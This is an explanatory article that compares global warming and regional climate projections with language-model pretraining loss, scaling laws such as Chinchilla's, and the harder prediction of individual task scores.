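# Global warming and regional climate impacts as an analogy for pretraining loss and AI capabilities

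## What are the two things being compared?

Global warming is the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature. Climate scientists project it with computer models of the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. Pretraining loss is the average error that a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) makes when it predicts text, and developers can estimate it before they train a large model. Specialists in both fields predict the average more successfully than particular outcomes, but people mostly ask about the outcomes. For example, a farmer needs to know about rain in one valley, and a hospital considering a language model needs to know how often the model will misread a prescription.

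Climate scientists have spent decades developing methods for estimating local conditions from the global average, and some of those methods may have counterparts for language models. To judge whether they do, we first need to know what each field measures and in what order.

### From emissions to impacts

The climate chain starts with emissions from burning coal, oil and gas, which add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and alter the planet's energy balance. Climate scientists call such a change a forcing when its cause lies outside the climate system. The glossary of the Sixth Assessment Report by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a forcing as the change in the net flow of energy, downward minus upward, in watts per square metre. Volcanic particles and changes in the Sun's output also cause forcings. In response to the added carbon dioxide, the surface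 warms until the balance returns, which takes at least decades because the oceans store so much heat.

Global mean temperature is the surface temperature averaged over the whole Earth, usually for a year or longer. The IPCC measures global warming as the rise in this temperature above a baseline, commonly the 1850–1900 average, and averages over 20 or 30 years so that single hot or cold years have little effect. A warming level is a specific rise above the baseline, such as 2 °C. Scientists use warming levels to compare regional conditions across scenarios that reach the same temperature at different dates.

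A region's climate depends on the global state, the region's own features, such as mountains and coasts, and influences from distant parts of the world. Impacts are the effects of that climate on people and ecosystems. The IPCC uses the term "climatic impact-driver" for a physical condition (a mean, an event or an extreme) that causes them, and the same change may harm one group and help another. The amount of harm depends on exposure, meaning who and what is in the affected area, and on vulnerability. For example, a heatwave of a given strength kills more people in a city where they are more vulnerable because they lack air conditioning.

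Scientists use climate models to connect most of these links. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, describes a climate model as a set of equations for how energy and matter interact in the ocean, atmosphere and land, which a supercomputer solves repeatedly to represent the passage of time. The model divides the Earth into a three-dimensional grid of cells. UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, likens the grid to "virtual weather stations" at the corners of the cells. Cells in a typical global model are roughly 100 to 200 kilometres across. A thunderstorm is far smaller, so modellers approximate its effect on the cell with a formula.

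Nobody knows what future emissions will be, so modellers work with scenarios. A scenario is a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future may develop, for instance in technology and prices. The IPCC stresses that it is not a forecast. A projection is a simulation of how the climate would respond if emissions followed a given scenario. A prediction instead starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates what will actually happen next.

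The climate fluctuates even under constant forcing. The best-known example is El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Modellers estimate the size of these fluctuations, called internal variability, by running one model several times from slightly different starting states. Because the climate system is chaotic, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. This limits how well anyone can predict the state of the system on a given future date, but the IPCC notes that its statistics may remain predictable.

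### From compute to effects in use

The AI chain starts with the inputs to training. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, names three that developers scale up: the amount of data, the size of the model in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training).

Most of that compute traditionally goes into pretraining. The model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability in similar contexts.

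Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model does this. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, and the loss is the average penalty over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose a text begins "After a dry week," and continues with three tokens, "rain fell overnight". The model might assign these tokens the following simplified probabilities.

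| Token that came next | Probability from the model | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | 1 |
| fell | 1/4 | 2 |
| overnight | 1/8 | 3 |

The penalties add up to 6 bits, so the loss is 6 ÷ 3 = 2 bits per token. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* explains a bit as one yes-no question, so it takes three bits to single out a token to which the model gave one chance in eight. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which only changes the unit, and 2 bits become about 1.39 "nats". Perplexity expresses the same loss as two raised to the number of bits, here 2² = 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the average penalty is the same as for a blind choice among four equally likely tokens.

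Pretraining loss is this average on held-out text, which developers keep out of the training data. Lower loss is better, and it falls with more compute, whereas temperature rises with more forcing. A scaling law is a formula that gives the loss from the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. Developers fit it to small models and use it to predict the loss of large ones.

Users want a model that answers questions, writes working programs and translates decently, rather than one that merely has a low loss. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is a task score. MMLU, for example, consists of exam-style questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. BIG-Bench is a collection of tasks, and Bowman reproduces results for 202 of them.

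Several things besides pretraining affect a model's score on a task. As Bowman explains, a model fresh from pretraining tends to continue an instruction as if it were a piece of text instead of carrying it out. Developers correct this in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good examples. The tester also chooses a harness, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and memory and sets the number of attempts. Post-training and the harness can each change a model's score after its pretraining loss has been measured.

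Effects in use are the furthest removed from pretraining loss, and they depend on what people do with the system. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got the model to discuss any topic, which no score on a role-play test would have revealed.

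### Earlier statements of the contrast

Bowman, who worked at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, wrote that scaling laws let developers predict "some coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable a future model will be. He added that the laws generally cover only pretraining loss. Loss correlates with average usefulness over many practical tasks, but he thought it was largely impossible to predict when a model would acquire a specific skill. Performance on the BIG-Bench tasks tended to improve with scale when he looked at them together, but on individual tasks it improved gradually or abruptly, stayed level, got worse or fluctuated. He therefore described a laboratory that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box". His example is GPT-3. Its developers apparently discovered only after training that it could learn a practical task from a handful of examples, and people didn't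 find out that it could reason step by step until months after its public release.

That was the position in early 2023. Some researchers now claim that capabilities are more predictable than this, but the basic observation has held up. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a surprisingly strong correlation between loss and task performance that is still "far from absolute".

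The comparison to weather is slightly older. Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, observed that smooth general progress can coexist with abrupt change in a specific ability "for the same reason that daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages". Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of that paper, made the same comparison in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He said that developers can sometimes predict the loss, a statistical average, to several significant figures, but that specific abilities are like the weather on a particular day. Three years later he told Patel that the overall trend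 had gone about as he expected, but he was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

Regional climate is a better counterpart to a task score than weather is, because both are long-run statistics with an uncertain response to a known push. A tester who reruns a benchmark on the same model will usually get a similar score, but developers can't be sure beforehand how the score will respond when they add compute. Nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year because small differences in today's atmosphere grow too fast. No published work appears to develop the comparison of global and regional climate to loss and task scores.

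A related result shows both sides of this contrast within a single AI weather-forecasting model. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) reports scaling laws for individual variables at each forecast range, as well as for the global error. At six hours, the global error falls along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grows. At the longest ranges, the fits are inconsistent and are poor for some variables, including upper-level humidity and north–south wind near the surface.

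### Matching the quantities

The analogy usually pairs global mean temperature with pretraining loss, and regional climate with task scores. But "regional climate" covers different kinds of quantities. The temperature of southern Spain is one of the local values averaged to get the global mean, but its rainfall is measured in different units and can't be part of that average.

Overall loss, like global temperature, can be divided into parts. Held-out text may contain news, fiction and computer code, and the overall loss is the average of the losses on each kind of text, weighted by number of tokens. Loss on code therefore corresponds to the temperature of a region. Task loss is the loss on only the correct answers or expert solutions for one task. It is similar to the loss on one kind of text because it has the same unit and formula, but the answers need not occur in the held-out text.

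A task score corresponds to rainfall or crop damage. Ganguli and colleagues explain abrupt jumps by calling a task "a tiny slice" of the model's output distribution, which can change fast while the whole changes smoothly. That accounts well for task loss, but it leaves out how answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that the result on a multiple-choice question depends on how the correct option compares with a few specific wrong ones. Say the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.3. It answers correctly if the three wrong options have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but wrongly if one of them has 0.5. The loss on the correct option is about 1.7 bits in both cases.

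Amodei gave Patel an example of steady progress that a right-or-wrong score doesn't show. As models grow, the probability they assign to the correct answer to an addition problem may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before they get the problem right. The loss on that answer halves, from about 20 bits to about 10, while the score stays near zero. A crop can respond to heat similarly, with little damage up to some temperature and heavy damage above it.

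| Climate | Language models | Basis of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions and forcing | Data, parameters and compute | Inputs that people largely control |
| Scenario | Assumed path of investment and training | Both make the result conditional |
| Global mean temperature | Pretraining loss | Average over all places, or over all tokens |
| Warming level | Fixed value of the loss | Common point for comparing local results |
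| Temperature of one region | Loss on one kind of text | A part of the average |
| Rainfall or crop damage in one region | Task score | A different quantity from the average |
| Internal variability | Differences between training runs that share everything but their random starting values | Variation without any change in the inputs |
| Exposure and vulnerability | Post-training, harness and manner of use | Conditions outside the average that alter the outcome |
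| Impacts | Effects in use | What people finally care about |
| Downscaling | Loss-to-score curve | Route from the average to the particular |

The last row pairs two families of methods, downscaling and loss-to-score curves. Downscaling derives local climate information from the coarse output of a global model. The term does not refer here to making an AI model smaller. A loss-to-score curve is a fitted function that predicts a task score from a loss.

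Economists need the whole chain, and their climate and AI models represent its middle differently. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) sets out a procedure for turning global mean temperature into a map of regional temperatures, which models of local damage then use. The AI research institute Epoch AI built a counterpart, *GATE* (2025), which it classes as an "integrated assessment model", a term familiar from climate economics. GATE links investment to compute, compute to the share of work tasks that AI can automate, and automation to economic output, part of which is reinvested. It goes directly from compute to automated tasks, without modelling separate abilities in between. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE does not capture how differences between tasks, such as whether they are manual or cognitive, routine or not, make some harder to automate than others.

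## How predictable are global warming and pretraining loss?

Some projections of global warming are more than fifty years old, so climate scientists can compare them with the temperatures that followed. Predictions of pretraining loss have a shorter history, but developers can check them as soon as they finish training the model. Both kinds of prediction have a good record, provided that certain conditions hold.

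### Old projections of warming

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake et al., 2020) collects 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Fourteen came from eleven research papers, and the other three from the first three IPCC reports. The main count leaves out an eighteenth projection, from the IPCC's 2007 report, because ten years of observations were too few to judge it. The paper compares each projection with observed temperatures only for the years after publication. Matching earlier temperatures is an easier test, since modellers may have adjusted their models to fit them.

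For each projection, Hausfather and colleagues calculated the warming trend from the publication date to the end of 2017, or to the end of the projection if sooner. They compared it with the trends in five records of observed temperature. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it.

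A projection can fail because the modeller misjudged how strongly the climate responds to a forcing, or because the modeller assumed the wrong forcing. The second error has little to do with physics, since future emissions depend on economies, technology and politics. Gavin Schmidt (2019) points out in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that some early modellers assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, which was too high, so even a model with perfect physics would have projected the wrong warming. Hausfather's team, which included Schmidt, found that eight of the 17 projections used a forcing significantly stronger or weaker than the best estimates of what happened.

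To remove this error, they compared the warming per unit of forcing and expressed it as warming per doubling of carbon dioxide:

warming per doubling = 3.7 W/m² × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling atmospheric CO2 produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so a projection with 0.5 °C of warming for each W/m² would give 1.85 °C of warming per doubling. The team calculated the same quantity from the observed temperatures and 1,000 estimates of the actual human-caused forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

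The best-known case is a set of three scenarios that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988. Scenario B, which they thought most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because they overestimated methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore roughly 20% too high (1.54/1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

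Five projections passed only after the correction, and one, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, passed only before it. Mitchell's projection had matched the observed warming because two errors cancelled. He ignored the delay in warming caused by the ocean's uptake of heat, so his warming per unit of forcing was too high, but he considered only carbon dioxide, so his forcing was too low.

The remaining two projections failed both tests. S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider projected too little warming in 1971 because they left out some of the effects of the stratosphere and water vapour. Hansen's Scenario C assumed nearly constant forcing after 2000. The surface keeps warming for a while after forcing levels off, so dividing the warming by the forcing exaggerates the response. Schmidt accepts that the correction doesn't work well in such a case.

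The increase from 10 to 14 somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and below 0 for a projection worse than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Estimates of past forcing are uncertain, largely because of aerosols (fine particles in the air), and this uncertainty makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Even so, the team found no systematic bias toward too much or too little warming. The projections from the 1970s are especially impressive because many scientists then believed the world had been cooling for decades.

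### Why the global average fluctuates less

Predictions of global warming succeed partly because they average over regions. Winds and ocean currents move heat around, so an unusually warm month in one region often coincides with an unusually cold one elsewhere. These differences largely cancel in the global mean, but the effect of greenhouse gases remains because they warm almost every region.

The size of the reduction depends on how independent the regions are. If *n* regions fluctuate independently and by the same typical amount, their average fluctuates less by a factor of √*n*. For example, if a hundred such regions each vary by about 1 °C, their average varies by about 0.1 °C. Real regional fluctuations cancel less completely because neighbouring regions tend to be warm or cold together. El Niño warms so much of the Pacific that it can noticeably raise the global mean for a year.

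Averaging over a decade or more removes much of the remaining variability. Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Summary for Policymakers*, which condenses the physical science in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, estimate that humans caused 1.07 °C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. Internal variability contributed between −0.2 and +0.2 °C over the same period.

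Averaging also makes pretraining loss more predictable. A model may assign a high probability to one token and a very low one to the next, but this variation has little effect on the mean over millions of tokens.

### How much warming per doubling?

Averaging can't remove uncertainty about the climate's response to forcing. Scientists describe that response with the equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once the climate has fully adjusted. This sensitivity is larger than the warming measure in Hausfather's comparison, which applies while the oceans are still warming in response to the forcing.

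The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, still the latest according to Somerville (2025), gives a best estimate of 3 °C for the long-term warming from a doubling of CO2. The likely range (at least a two-in-three chance) is 2.5 to 4 °C, and the very likely range (at least a nine-in-ten chance) is 2 to 5 °C. The previous report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and no best estimate.

Better climate models have not by themselves narrowed the range of estimates for climate sensitivity. According to Allan and colleagues, the newest models represent more processes at a finer resolution, but their sensitivities vary more than the previous generation's. Their sensitivities are also higher on average, because clouds amplify warming more strongly in them. The IPCC therefore combined the model results with observed warming and other evidence about sensitivity.

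The warming projections for 2081–2100 in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report are uncertain because both future emissions and the climate's response to them are uncertain. Warming since 1850–1900 is very likely to be 2.1 to 3.5 °C in the intermediate emissions scenario, 1.0 to 1.8 °C in the very low one, and 3.3 to 5.7 °C in the very high one. The ranges for the two extreme scenarios don't overlap, so a single forecast of global temperature requires a forecast of emissions.

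### A formula for pretraining loss

A developer who is planning a large model decides how big it will be and how much text to train it on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised a scaling law that estimates the loss from these two choices:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Each of the three terms stands for a separate source of error.

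- *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next, so even this ideal loss is above zero. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability.
- *A*/*N*^α is the additional loss from the limited size of the model, even with perfect training. When α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces this term by about 21%.
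- *B*/*D*^β is the additional loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. It shrinks as the number of tokens grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Their fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Inserting those numbers gives:

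*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

This is about 2.8 bits, or a perplexity of about 7. The same calculation for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, gives 1.99 nats. The two models take a similar amount of compute to train, but the formula predicts a lower loss for the smaller one, which is trained on more text.

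The results matched the prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two models on 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of different kinds of text, and Chinchilla had the lower loss on all of them. Its average score on MMLU was also more than seven percentage points higher, but it scored lower in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

### The Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreement

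Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably as language models grow. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2.

Following the earlier advice was expensive. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on about one or two tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20. According to Hoffmann's analysis, most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

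Much of the explanation is the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and took some losses from partway through, before the rate had come down. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the bias to measurements from early in training.

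*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that also traced the discrepancy to how each team counted parameters, how it raised the learning rate at the start of training, and whether it tuned its settings separately for each model size. Such choices matter most for small models, and many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million parameters.

This dispute is over. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers use far more text per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. Although the two teams disagreed about the best way to reach a low loss, they agreed that the loss falls smoothly with scale.

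### The disputed constants

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found a problem with the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have Hoffmann's data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's other two methods supported the ratio of 20 used to train Chinchilla.

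Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a suspiciously narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, whereas the original team probably had fewer than 500.

They identified two causes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raised the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original team's fitting program also averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this second mistake. The table shows the results of applying three sets of constants to Chinchilla, in nats per token.

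| Constants | *E* | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Hoffmann's, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatches in the sums. The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but this overstates the agreement because *E*, which developers can't reduce, makes up most of the total. The two terms they can reduce add up to 0.247 nats with the rounded constants and 0.157 with the refitted ones.

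The division between the terms matters when a developer chooses the size of a model. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so making the model 1% larger on a fixed budget means training on about 1% fewer tokens. The model-size term then falls by about α% of its value, while the data term rises by about β% of its value. At the best split, these changes cancel:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

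For Chinchilla, the refitted constants give about 0.028 on both sides, so 20 tokens per parameter is close to ideal. The rounded constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which wrongly suggests that the developers should have used a smaller model and more text. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio hardly changes as compute grows if α and β are nearly equal.

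No single set of constants applies to all language models. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web text, and got an *E* of about 1.87 and exponents of 0.35. The training method can also change the best split of a compute budget between model size and data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann's rule prescribes, and should be correspondingly smaller. The scaling law has the same form in each case, but developers have to fit it again when they change the data or the method.

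### Tuning and extrapolation

Even with a fixed dataset and method, a developer has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate. Poor choices raise the loss, and if they raise it more for some small models than for others, the losses don't follow a clear curve.

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a scaling law needs. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried different numbers of hyperparameter settings and kept the best results.

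| Settings tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too much noise for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random settings therefore have about a 28% chance of including at least one that good at 4 million parameters, and about a 73% chance at 134 million. An extensive search with small models is still feasible, because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

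Other choices mattered less, though some improved the fit considerably. The law was visible however Lourie and colleagues counted parameters. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error on the test models by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

Even with good tuning, predictions far beyond the data can be unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out. The main cause was uncertainty in *E*, which small models constrain poorly because their losses are still far above it. As models grow, the other terms shrink, and any error in *E* makes up a larger share of the prediction error.

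The same is true of the constants in Chinchilla's scaling law. The losses predicted by Hoffmann's unrounded values and Epoch AI's refit differ by 0.05 nats at Chinchilla's size, and would differ by about 0.10 nats for a hypothetical model with 100 times as many parameters and tokens. That is a small part of the total loss, but it is more than the entire further reduction that either formula predicts from scaling beyond that larger model.

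Such errors can reverse a decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs for a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. The designs, called pre-norm and post-norm, differ in where they place the layers that keep internal signals at a steady scale. Loss is a reasonable basis for choosing between them, since models of equal loss trained on the same data tend to have similar capabilities. Post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those in the experiment if each design had its own *E*, but not if both shared the same *E*. The team preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune.

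### The conditions for a good prediction

Global mean temperature and average pretraining loss are both predictable, but under different conditions. Climate scientists can project global temperature well when they know the path of forcing, though some uncertainty about climate sensitivity remains. Hausfather's correction used forcing estimates that became available only after the projections were made, so it shows skill at modelling the climate's response, not at predicting emissions. Projecting the temperature in 2080 requires predicting both emissions and the climate's response to them.

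Developers are better placed in this respect because they choose the number of parameters and tokens themselves. They can forecast a large model's loss before they finish training it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. These forecasts require a fixed, well-tuned training recipe, and they are most reliable when the large model isn't too far beyond the scale of the small models used to make them. A new dataset or training method can change the constants in the scaling law, whereas the physics that links forcing to warming stays the same whatever path emissions take.

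## Why is regional climate harder to project than global warming?

Most differences between regions average out over the whole Earth, but a projection for the American Midwest or northern Italy has to include them. Natural fluctuations don't cancel out over such a small area, and a shift in the winds can matter as much as the warming. Local pollution adds another forcing, and some important processes are too small for a climate model's grid. Better models could reduce several of these uncertainties, but not the uncertainty from natural fluctuations.

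### Fluctuations that don't cancel

*Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years* (Deser, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) examined 40 runs of one American climate model to find out how large these fluctuations can be. Every run had the same initial ocean, land and sea ice, and the same forcing, with carbon dioxide rising from about 380 parts per million in 2000 to about 570 in 2060. Only the initial state of the atmosphere differed, and only slightly, so all later differences between the runs are due to internal variability.

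The average of the 40 runs approximates the forced change, because fluctuations in separate runs are unrelated and mostly cancel. Subtracting this average from a single run leaves that run's internal variability. The table shows results for three pairs of contrasting runs. All values are changes from 2010 to 2060, averaged over the United States without Alaska and Hawaii.

| Quantity | Forced change | Internal variability | Total change |
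|---|---|---|---|
| Winter temperature, coolest run | +2.1 °C | −1.3 °C | +0.8 °C |
| Winter temperature, warmest run | +2.1 °C | +1.3 °C | +3.4 °C |
| Summer temperature, a cool run | +2.1 °C | −1.0 °C | +1.1 °C |
| Summer temperature, a warm run | +2.1 °C | +1.2 °C | +3.3 °C |
| Summer rainfall, a dry run | +0.13 mm a day | −0.31 mm a day | −0.18 mm a day |
| Summer rainfall, a wet run | +0.13 mm a day | +0.31 mm a day | +0.44 mm a day |

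Winters warm about four times as much in one run as in another, although emissions are identical. Over all the world's land, however, winter warming between 2005 and 2060 ranges only from about 2.1 to 2.5 °C across the 40 runs. Even the direction of the change in rainfall is uncertain. By 2060, total rainfall over the 92-day summer is about 17 mm lower than in 2010 in the dry run and about 40 mm higher in the wet one.

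This model exaggerates these fluctuations by roughly 15 to 25% in parts of North America. But Deser and colleagues found a similar variety of outcomes in 17 runs of a German model, in which summer rainfall varied somewhat more.

Xie, Deser and colleagues, in *Towards predictive understanding regional climate change*, say that in the tropics the atmosphere's internal variability is small compared with the forced change, but outside the tropics it is relatively large. In the 40 American runs, winter warming between 2005 and 2060 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 °C at Mazatlán, on Mexico's Pacific coast, while at Seattle it ranges from a cooling of 0.1 °C to a warming of 4.1 °C.

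The range for the whole United States is also wider than the range for Mazatlán. Averaging over a larger area doesn't always narrow the range, because a persistent change in the winds can warm or cool much of a continent at once.

Averaging many climate model runs helps scientists estimate the forced change, because the runs' fluctuations partly cancel. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) compared averages of three runs and of 50, and fluctuations were visibly smaller in the 50-run average, especially for single regions. If runs are independent, averaging three leaves 58% of a single run's typical fluctuation (1/√3), and averaging 50 leaves 14% (1/√50). But the average can't show what will happen in a particular city, because the real climate follows only one course, and nobody can predict its fluctuations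 more than about a decade ahead.

### Winds on which models disagree

Regional weather depends heavily on atmospheric circulation, which includes monsoons, storm tracks and jet streams (bands of fast wind high above the ground). *Atmospheric circulation as a source of uncertainty in climate change projections* (Shepherd, 2014) argues that scientists can be much less confident about changes in circulation than about changes in temperature, because different physics controls the two.

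Temperature depends mainly on thermodynamics, the physics of heat. Greenhouse gases directly alter Earth's energy balance, so the air becomes warmer and more humid. Circulation also depends on dynamics, the physics of forces and motion. Outside the tropics, greenhouse gases affect the winds mostly indirectly, by changing how weather systems carry momentum. Small errors in a model can therefore greatly change the winds it projects.

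Climate model results fit this account. Under a strong warming scenario, most of the models Shepherd considered agreed that every part of the world would warm over a century. Their agreement on whether rainfall would rise or fall was mostly limited to high latitudes. Since rainfall depends on both temperature and circulation, and the models agreed about temperature, he inferred that the disagreement about rainfall came from circulation. He also compared projections of winter winds over the North Atlantic at the end of this century from four models, with five runs of each, and found that the projected changes were qualitatively different.

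*Atmospheric Dynamics is the Largest Source of Uncertainty* supports Shepherd's inference for Europe. It attributes more than half of the variance between models in winter rainfall trends this century to circulation, in both northern and southern Europe. A substantial part of this variance occurs because the models' winds respond differently to the same forcing. Better models could reduce that part, though Shepherd noted that agreement between models had improved little in recent years.

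Researchers disagree about how much of the uncertainty comes from the models and how much from internal variability. Hawkins and Sutton estimated that differences between models become the larger source after about 15 years for regional temperature and 30 years for regional rainfall. Deser and colleagues object that their estimation method treated the smooth long-term curve of each run as its forced change, so it would count a fluctuation lasting several decades as forced change rather than internal variability.

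The two sources may also have a common origin. Shepherd compares the jet stream to a spring. A slack spring swings slowly and moves further when pushed. Similarly, if only a weak force returns the jet stream to its usual position, its natural shifts last longer and greenhouse gases move it further. A model that simulates these shifts unrealistically may therefore also get the response to greenhouse gases wrong. Simplified experiments support this idea, but Shepherd considers it an open question whether it applies to the real climate. One study he cites found that the theory correctly predicted the kind of response but not its size.

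A rainfall projection can still be useful if it gives probabilities. Shepherd describes an ensemble for winters in the North Atlantic and Eurasian region in which a single run has about a 30% chance of a 55-year rainfall trend opposite to the forced one. But the forcing roughly doubles the chance of a trend in the wettest third of the range. A drainage engineer can use that information even though a drier outcome remains possible.

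### Local forcing and small processes

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough to spread around the world, so its concentration is nearly the same everywhere. Aerosols usually fall or wash out within days or weeks, so they are concentrated near their sources. The dataset that Lütjens and colleagues analysed therefore gives carbon dioxide and methane as one global number per year, but has maps for black carbon (soot) and for sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms aerosols.

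Regional climate depends on more than global mean temperature. Suppose one continent cuts its sulphur emissions by as much as another raises them. Total emissions stay the same, but the first continent loses some of the cooling from aerosols and the second gains some. Winds may also change, because circulation depends on where a forcing acts as well as how strong it is. Pattern scaling, which multiplies global warming by a fixed local coefficient, fails for these local effects of aerosols.

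The approximate formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as thunderstorms and the drag of mountains on the wind, cause a different kind of error. A formula that works well today may fail in a warmer climate. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) ran an American atmosphere model at up to four times its reference concentration of carbon dioxide. They had to use a recent version of its formula for deep storm clouds because the previous version tended to become unstable when carbon dioxide increased. They also weakened the formula for air blocked by mountains when they enlarged the grid cells from about 100 km to about 400 km, because the formula's effect depends on cell size.

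Such errors add to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity. In a regional projection, a storm formula can also affect the winds, and therefore where rain falls. Shepherd suggests, as a hypothesis, that these formulas cause the persistent disagreement between models about circulation. Regional climate models have smaller cells, but they take the large-scale winds from a global model.

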